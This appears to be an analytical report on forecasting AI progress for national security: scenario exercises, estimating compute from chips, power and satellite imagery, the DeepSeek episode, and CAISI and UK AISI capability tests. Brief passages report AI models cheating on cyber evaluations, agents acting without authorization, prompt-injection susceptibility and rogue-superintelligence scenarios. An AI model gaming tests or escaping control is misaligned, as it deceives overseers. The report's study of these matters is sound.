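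The accompanying timeline has aged less well. It divided AI into narrow systems that perform one task, such as spam filters and facial recognition, and an AGI that might one day match people. Next to AGI, the council wrote, "AGI emergence and capability are unclear." The timeline had no place for a general-purpose system that does many tasks but still falls short of people at some of them, such as ChatGPT, which came out the following year. OpenAI had already provided an early sign of such systems in 2020, when it publicly described GPT-3, a model that could write, translate and answer questions. The council also gave data its own heading, "Data Will Be King", but mentioned computing capability only as one of several things that make AI possible.

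ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* page describes the purpose of *Global Trends* as helping policymakers prepare for an array of possible futures, so it would be unfair to judge it as a set of predictions. But it still gave readers in 2021 little reason to prepare for capable general-purpose AI within five years.

British officials have considered a wider range of possibilities. In 2023, the Government Office for Science drew on more than 50 experts to develop five scenarios for AI in 2030, which it published in 2025 as its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The scenarios differed in what the best models could do, who owned them, how safe they were, how people used them and the state of world politics. On June 15, 2026, the office released a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, because AI capabilities, investment and adoption had increased significantly since 2023. The new scenarios range from "Slow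 Burn" to "Take-Off". Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes "Slow Burn" as a scenario in which AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected.

A set of scenarios this broad covers almost any outcome, so it deserves little credit when events fall within it. A fairer test is how long officials kept using it after the facts had changed. The first set was almost three years old when the office replaced it, and departments were still asking for it. The office was right to redo the work instead of waiting for 2030, but a yearly update would suit the subject better. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) takes much the same approach with four scenarios and also stresses that they are not predictions.

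NATO's scientists look furthest ahead. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, released in April 2025, grouped AI with quantum technology as one of six major trends. It predicted that generative AI would transform scientific research and that the most advanced capabilities would probably be available to the public, including criminals and terrorists. Its AI chapter mentioned AGI in only one sentence, which said the effects would be "even more revolutionary" if anyone develops it. The report listed monitoring and defending computer networks among AI's military uses, but not attacking them, 14 months before the June 2026 warning about AI-driven attacks.

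Another criticism, made in *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, is that the report treats technology as an outside force that acts on politics, when culture and institutions also shape technology. This is a practical problem for AI because companies decide which models to release and governments decide who may buy the chips. A forecast that leaves out those decisions misses some of the main causes of AI developments.

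The closest thing to a public scan by an intelligence body is the Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), from Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. In May 2023 its analysts warned of a likelihood of "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that would lead to strategic surprise. They were right to expect rapid change, as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 advanced systems, later called the pace of development extraordinary in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But a minister can't tell from a general warning of surprise which capability to prepare for, or by when.

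### Scenarios about control and rivalry

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, covers the extreme cases that most official documents treat briefly. The report came out of a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa, held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, with the Privy Council Office. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials and AI researchers.

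They built the scenarios from three uncertainties. AI capabilities by 2030 could follow any of five paths, from a stall to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. People might or might not be able to control the systems. And the leading developers could be many, two or just one. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, of which they chose five to develop:

| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Main danger |
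|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026 | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | Accidents, arms races, people gradually losing influence |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue Superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | Human extinction |

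The main addition is to treat control and the number of leading developers as seriously as capability. An analyst who studies only foreign rivals would miss the danger in "Hyperpower" if the single owner were a domestic company. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also describe a dilemma for every country. A country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind, but one that adopts it too widely comes to depend on systems that may fail together. A middle course is hard to keep to if competitors continue to expand their use of AI, which is why Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend international agreements.

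The five scenarios were chosen because governments had neglected them, not because they were the most likely, so the fact that three involve superintelligence is not evidence that it is likely. The argument given for preparing anyway is that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would be too dangerous to ignore. That is a good reason to make plans, but it is less help in deciding how much to spend, since officials could say the same of a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, and a budget has to cover all these risks.

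Some of the scenarios are already becoming outdated. In "Precarious Precipice", AI agents in 2030 complete coding and engineering tasks that take an expert several hours or days. The best models were often doing this with programming jobs by late 2026, though the millions of humanoid robots in the same scenario have not appeared. The authors also developed only controllable versions of the futures without AGI, reasoning that less capable systems are easier to control, although they mention some risk from autonomous agents. This leaves a gap, because the unauthorized agents in customers' bank accounts and the Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications suggest that control can fail, on a smaller scale, well before AGI.

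### The closure of the office behind Global Trends

The United States no longer has the office that wrote *Global Trends*. On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, told staff that she was abolishing the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). The cut was part of a reorganization meant to shrink her office from nearly 2,000 employees in February to about 1,300.

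The group's main job was to produce a *Global Trends* report every four years. In ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, which gives the official reasons, Gabbard's office accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. Her team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards and conflicted with the president's national security priorities. Former officials gave The New York Times a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*: the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

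Outsiders can't judge the draft's quality without seeing it. But conflict with a president's priorities is a poor reason to fault long-range analysis, which is most useful when leaders learn from it about something they had not planned for. The Center for Climate and Security (2026), which opposed the closure, argued that destroying the government's capacity to analyze future trends, including those in AI, puts national security at risk.

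The fact sheet names no successor to the group. In it, Gabbard also directed IARPA, which had funded FUSE, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts. The U.S. Intelligence Community still publishes the Annual Threat Assessment, but it mainly covers the year ahead. The National Intelligence Council could take on longer-term analysis, but the official who oversaw it left in June 2026, and several of its senior staff reportedly went with him, according to Griffin in *Estimating the estimators*. In May 2026 the council's web page still listed the 2021 edition as the latest *Global Trends*. The study of AI's dangers that the Super Intelligence Force has requested from the president's science advisers may cover some of the same ground, but it is a single report.

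## Estimating who is building what from chips, power and people

To judge whether a company or country could train a frontier model, analysts can look for the chips, electricity, buildings and skilled people it would need. Most of these leave public traces, which are good evidence of how big a project is but much weaker evidence of how good the resulting model will be.

### Chips, legal and smuggled

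Developers train large models on accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic AI requires. Because some are much faster than others, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains a method that divides a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. This leaves out differences in memory and networking, which can also matter a lot in training.

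Company accounts and customs records reveal many legal chip purchases, but smuggling is harder to measure. The most detailed public estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted from export, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells. Dealers can legally sell these chips inside China, so they advertise, and reporters have found roughly 70 to 100 dealers. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The agreement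 is encouraging, though both estimates rely on some of the same news reports.

Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. Suppose investigators have found 150,000 smuggled chips. The true total would be about 190,000 if they catch 80% of the trade, but 1.5 million if they catch 10%. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and can't confidently choose between them.

Individual cases are uncertain too. Prosecutors accuse Wally Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China, and he has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI notes that prosecutors explicitly traced only $510 million of those servers to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, or some of them may be in a warehouse.

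Trade statistics raise the same problem on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. The increase could reflect new data centers in Malaysia, smuggling or both. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions later work on trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

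Procurement notices are more specific but cover much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is too few to train a frontier model, but most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry, so the notices help show who wants the chips and which intermediaries supply them. Such purchases are easy to hide, since the sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts and C4ADS could count only the chips named in the documents.

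For chips that China makes itself, analysts can look further up the supply chain. Huawei's AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Analysts can use a bottleneck like this to estimate maximum production without finding every factory or counting every chip.

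### Reading a data center from above

Large data centers are difficult to hide. They usually have cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers turn satellite pictures of this equipment into an estimate of power. They count the cooling units, estimate from the fans how much heat each unit can remove, and calculate:

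IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers use, and the overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

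The method produces large errors when researchers misidentify the cooling equipment. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method is also hard to apply to Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

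Researchers can also use repeated images to tell roughly when a building starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 one new building had cooling towers, but no water vapor was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so the researchers judged that the building was not yet running at full capacity. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front. In August they estimated the whole site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That figure assumes that chips fill 76% of the racks, the rate reported for the surrounding district. Photographs of the roof can't show how many racks are filled, and if only half were, the total would be about 53,000.

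Analysts also can't infer much about computing speed from power unless they know the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents at that site, or about 840 per megawatt. Horinger gets about 480 per megawatt from its Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects Omaha's power to grow by two-thirds by late 2028 and its computing capacity to grow more than fourfold as Google installs newer chips. An analyst who tracked only electricity would miss most of the increase in computing capacity.

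Satellite images are useful for checking what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from April 3 show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had been offered permits for 15.

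A government that wanted to conceal a large project could divide the chips among smaller sites, put the cooling equipment indoors, or run the fans over half-empty halls. Each option costs money or slows training, but the first two would hide the project from many outside researchers. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can intercept messages, so they can probably find more.

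It is harder to tell who uses a site, because cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret and a picture can't show the tenant. Sometimes analysts learn who the user will be before there is anything to photograph. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab DeepSeek is planning a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab. If the report is right, satellites should be able to follow the site's construction before it opens in late 2027 or early 2028.

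### From megawatts to a training run

Analysts can use an estimate of a site's power to work out how much arithmetic it could do. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts, and each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100 using 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of this speed over a 90-day training run, or about 7.8 million seconds.

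100 megawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 70,000 chips

70,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 operations

The result looks precise, but the analysts have seen only the cooling equipment. They don't know the utilization, the length of the run or how much of the site the developer used for it. The table shows what happens if they change these assumptions:

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
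| Utilization of 20% or 50% | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Run of 30 or 180 days | 7.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| A quarter of the site or all of it | 5.4 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| All three together | 9.1 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^26 |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest, but the three assumptions are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the analysts are 90% sure of each range and the three are independent, the combined 90% range is roughly twelvefold, from about 2 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26. (This treats each uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) The original estimate is near the top because it is based on the developer using the whole site.

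There are other sources of error. Epoch AI believes that most frontier developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which would double the speed of an H100. The power estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more, and a developer may join several sites for one training run.

The calculation is more useful for ruling things out. On the same assumptions, a 3-megawatt site would need about eight years to perform 2.2 × 10^26 operations. If that is all the power a group has, and it can't rent more, analysts can be fairly confident that it isn't training a model on that scale.

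### Researchers, papers and released models

Chips are of little use without people who know how to train models on them. Author lists, conference programs and professional networking profiles show where researchers work and when they move. If a company hires several people who have run large training projects, it is probably planning one. But researchers also move for pay, visas or family. Analysts who follow only famous names will also overlook recent graduates. Companies can hide their staff fairly easily by asking them to delete their profiles and stay away from conferences.

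Published papers often appear months after a lab starts using the methods they describe, and a lab can hide its work by not publishing. Occasionally, a halt in publication is itself a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. A similar halt would be weaker evidence in AI today because secrecy is routine among commercial labs.

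Open-weight releases provide much better evidence. A developer publishes the weights, the numbers that a model has learned in training, and anyone can then run the model and test it. If the developer also discloses how much text it used, analysts can estimate the computing power that went into training:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are words or pieces of words. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and in some designs only some of them are active for each token. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and four to correct the model.

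Labs hold some models back, so a released model shows only the minimum its developer can do. Released models also give capabilities to people whom a count of chips would miss. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

### Why compute does not determine capability

Two labs with identical chips can produce very different models because the result also depends on the training methods, the data, and how much computing the model does when it answers a question. These other factors improve quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months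 later, a newer model did equally well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, but the decline slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) earlier estimated a decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of the decline may come from companies selling access at a loss. But even a fivefold annual fall means that many more groups will soon be able to afford a capability that is expensive today.

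These figures measure the cost of running models, so analysts can't apply them directly to training. But training also becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, then after two years a developer could match the result of the 2.2 × 10^26 run with about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, or one-ninth of the same site for 90 days. A list of the largest sites would still help analysts judge who might lead the field, but it would become less useful for judging who could build something already known to be dangerous. For the same reason, any fixed amount of compute becomes a poorer warning sign over time.

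### Learning from a rival's model

A lab can save still more computing power through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as an efficient way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance. Developers routinely distill their own models, but the practice is disputed when a lab distills a competitor's model without permission.

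On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies also listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They concluded from the scale that distillation was central to the companies' work, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China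 of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

Satellites and customs records can't detect any of this. Buying a billion tokens at $10 per million would cost only $10,000, which is barely noticeable in a lab's spending. The best evidence is in the American companies' logs, but a customer can disguise itself by spreading requests across many accounts. Even complete logs would show only what a lab requested, not how much its model improved as a result.

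Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that labs relying on distillation build on "fragile foundations" and should have little confidence in the models they produce, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He is probably right that copying a model makes it hard to overtake, and a lab that loses access to the model it copies may fall behind. But a follower's model can still be dangerous, because a hacker can use any model capable of breaking into the target network, even if better ones exist. Kratsios also promised to share intelligence on these campaigns with American companies, which may help them recognize disguised requests.

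### Computing rented abroad

A lab can also rent chips in a country where it has no buildings. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2025). An analyst counting chips in China would have missed this computing power, and one looking at Malaysia might have attributed it to Malaysia. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented computing because American rules generally permitted it.

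On November 19, 2026, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that suppliers now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centers that already do so have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The Commerce Department also required licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempted some American-owned buyers.

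The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so around 760 H100s would reach the threshold. They would use about one megawatt, far too little to stand out from space. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among data centers that function as one, because the rule counts linked sites together.

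The rule could improve the evidence as well as limit access, because license applications should reveal customers that satellites can't. ChinaTalk had argued that the US government could not know how China uses computing power unless it could check customers' identities. The most determined customers will probably still hide behind shell companies, and some may move to data centers with chips from outside the American supply chain.

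### The DeepSeek surprise of January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, then the most advanced in the world, and spent about $180 million on two data centers, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Chinese media had discussed the fund's chips since at least 2023.

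DeepSeek didn't hide its progress either. In May 2024 it released its V2 model with a paper explaining how the design reduced costs, and charged so little for it that Chinese competitors cut their prices. In November it let the public try an early version of R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. In late December it published the weights of V3, the model underlying R1, with a detailed technical report. The finished R1 followed on January 20, 2025, and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several math and programming tests.

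Markets reacted a week later, on January 27, after DeepSeek's free app had topped Apple's American download chart. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value. President Trump described DeepSeek as a wake-up call for American industry.

Much of the alarm was about a cost of less than $6 million. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gave the training time as 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure left out its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the later training that turned V3 into R1. Many commentators compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on entire businesses. High-Flyer's two data centers had cost more than 30 times the V3 figure.

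The narrow claim was believable, and analysts could have checked it with public information. V3 used 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula for training operations gives about 3.3 × 10^24. If an H800 can perform 10^15 operations a second, 2.788 million chip-hours would allow about 10^25 operations at full speed. The chips would have had to achieve about a third of that, which is an ordinary rate. DeepSeek could have exaggerated its efficiency in other ways, but it didn't need impossibly fast chips or a large hidden cluster to produce V3.

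A satellite search for DeepSeek's training run would probably have found nothing. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for just under two months. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips needed about 3 megawatts, or 3% of the power of the site in the earlier example.

Investors were surprised because many had assumed that better AI would always require more chips, and that American export controls would keep China well behind. They then concluded too quickly that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. Developers may well buy more chips when they can get more from each one. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

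Officials had less reason to be surprised by the hardware. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first export controls, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. Controls take time to work because they don't remove chips that a rival already has, so it was unrealistic to expect them to stop a Chinese lab by 2024. Distillation may also have helped DeepSeek, since the period covered by the September 2026 accusations overlaps with the releases of V3 and R1, but the published accounts don't establish how much it contributed.

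It is hard to say whether this was an intelligence failure, because the agencies have not published what they told leaders beforehand. Some of the facts were secret, including DeepSeek's total spending and how many chips it could use, and no amount of collection could have revealed when the market would panic. But the most important evidence was public. A competent analyst could have read the V3 report, run the model, checked the arithmetic and warned ministers in the first week of January that a Chinese lab was close to the frontier and was about to finish a reasoning model. CAISI did test DeepSeek's models later that year. On the public record, the episode was mostly a failure to read what DeepSeek had already published, which more satellites or spies would not have corrected.

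## Testing AI models to learn what they can do

Counting chips can suggest who is able to train a frontier model, but analysts have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. These capability evaluations are an unusually direct source of intelligence. Cold War analysts could seldom obtain a Soviet missile to test, whereas analysts today can download an open-weight Chinese model and start testing it the same day.

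### From a worry to a test

Suppose a minister asks whether criminals could use a new Chinese model to break into a company without an expert's help. A written quiz on computer security would show how much the model knows, but a real attack takes many steps, and the attacker has to recover from mistakes. Testers therefore build cyber ranges, practice networks with deliberate weaknesses.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, on a cyber range called "The Last Ones". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the range as a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

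Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

From this score, the testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it and gives it a way in. They made no stronger claim because the test range has no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the end that its builders deliberately included.

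One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. But criminals don't need a reliable tool. If the true rate were 10%, a gang with a way into 20 similar companies would have an 88% chance of completing the attack on at least one.

The testers also asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, into working attacks. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Together, the two tests suggest that Kimi K3 is more dangerous to neglected networks than to people using a well-maintained browser.

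### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A success proves that a model can do a task at least once, but a model may fail only because the testers wrote poor instructions, left out a useful tool or stopped it too early. A more patient attacker might get more out of the same model, so analysts should usually read a score as the least the model can do.

The tools and computing power a model is given can greatly affect its test results. In late 2024, the best outside software for running models as agents raised their average success on a programming test by almost 40%, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute has since found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, and that the measured speed of progress at the frontier also changes. Testers who allow little computing power can therefore miss both how capable a model is and how quickly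 models are improving.

When a model refuses a task, it can also look as if it lacks the ability to do it. In the Kimi K3 exercise, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, whose safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

Luck also matters when there are few attempts. A model that completes an attack 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row.

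Test scores can overstate what a model can do. A developer may have trained the model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. The model may also find a shortcut that earns points without doing the task. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers need to read the record of what the model did before they accept a surprising success.

When testers compare models from different countries, the difference between two lower bounds can overstate or understate the true gap. Suppose an American model scores 80 and a Chinese model 60. If the testers know the American model well but miss 15 points of the Chinese model's ability, the true gap is 5 points, not 20. If they instead miss 15 points of the American model's ability, the true gap is 35.

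### What CAISI has found about Chinese models

CAISI's first published evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the kind of malicious instructions an attacker might hide in a web page to hijack an agent. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more expensive, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

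Figures that CAISI published in December 2025 show DeepSeek's V3.1 solving 40% of the hacking challenges in a test called Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 but only 46.9% for Opus 4. On PhD-level science questions, V3.1 narrowly beat Opus 4. These scores are more mixed than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested in the announcement from NIST, the standards body that houses CAISI, where he said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Lutnick's department tests Chinese models and also promotes American ones, so the scores are better evidence than the press release.

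The December figures came from an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI considered it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but the model did no better than V3.1 on Cybench. CAISI also measured censorship and found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. In its first month, people downloaded it a tenth as often as they had R1. Download counts help analysts judge how widely a model has spread, but not who is using it.

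In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on May 1, 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The scores below are from six of its nine tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
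| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PhD-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that:

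probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each extra 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and this 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 12.5 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then expressed V4's gap in months by finding the American model closest to V4 in ability, which was GPT-5, released by OpenAI about eight months earlier.

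The result depends partly on which tests CAISI included and how it weighted them. It gave equal weight to five subjects, so one set of abstract puzzles counted as much as three mathematics exams. V4 was close to the frontier in mathematics but far behind on the puzzles. CAISI did choose its tests in advance, which prevented it from picking the ones that favored American models. Even so, an analyst worried about hacking should look at the hacking results, in which V4 solved less than half as many challenges as GPT-5.5.

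Other estimates of the gap were smaller. CAISI noted that on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as two-month-old American models. DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. UK AISI, which looked only at cyber tasks, found V4 and GLM-5.2 similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Published estimates of V4's lag therefore range from two to eight months. An intelligence assessment should state which tasks the lag refers to and that it concerns only released models.

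CAISI's finding on cost had also changed since 2025. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI compared the full cost of tasks that both models solved, which is better than comparing list prices because some models use many more tokens to reach the same answer.

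CAISI (2026) examined the security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as well as its capabilities in a later report. The Kimi K3 assessment with UK AISI, released on July 23, is the latest in the series. It was narrower than the V4 evaluation because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from the V8 test alone.

The testers made up for this with speed. They published seven days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, compared with 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking. That was four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, which matters for warning because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese summary of its report. Three days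 would be enough for a first look at a model's hacking ability, but probably not for a careful study of its abilities in biology.

### Britain's figures for hacking, biology and chemistry

UK AISI published its latest trends report, which covers two years of testing, on December 18, 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Models were then completing apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, the institute also tested the first model able to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.

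The institute measured progress by how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate. In early 2023 the figure was under ten minutes. By mid-2025 it had passed an hour, having doubled roughly every eight months. The institute described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster.

Later evidence supports that caution. A task length of one hour in mid-2025 would grow to a little under five hours by December 2026 if it doubled every eight months, and to about 23 hours if it doubled every four. UK AISI has since reported that the length now doubles every few months. The range "The Last Ones" takes an expert about 20 hours, and by the summer of 2026 two models were already completing it more than half the time. The range isn't part of the same set of tasks, but the result fits the faster rate much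 better.

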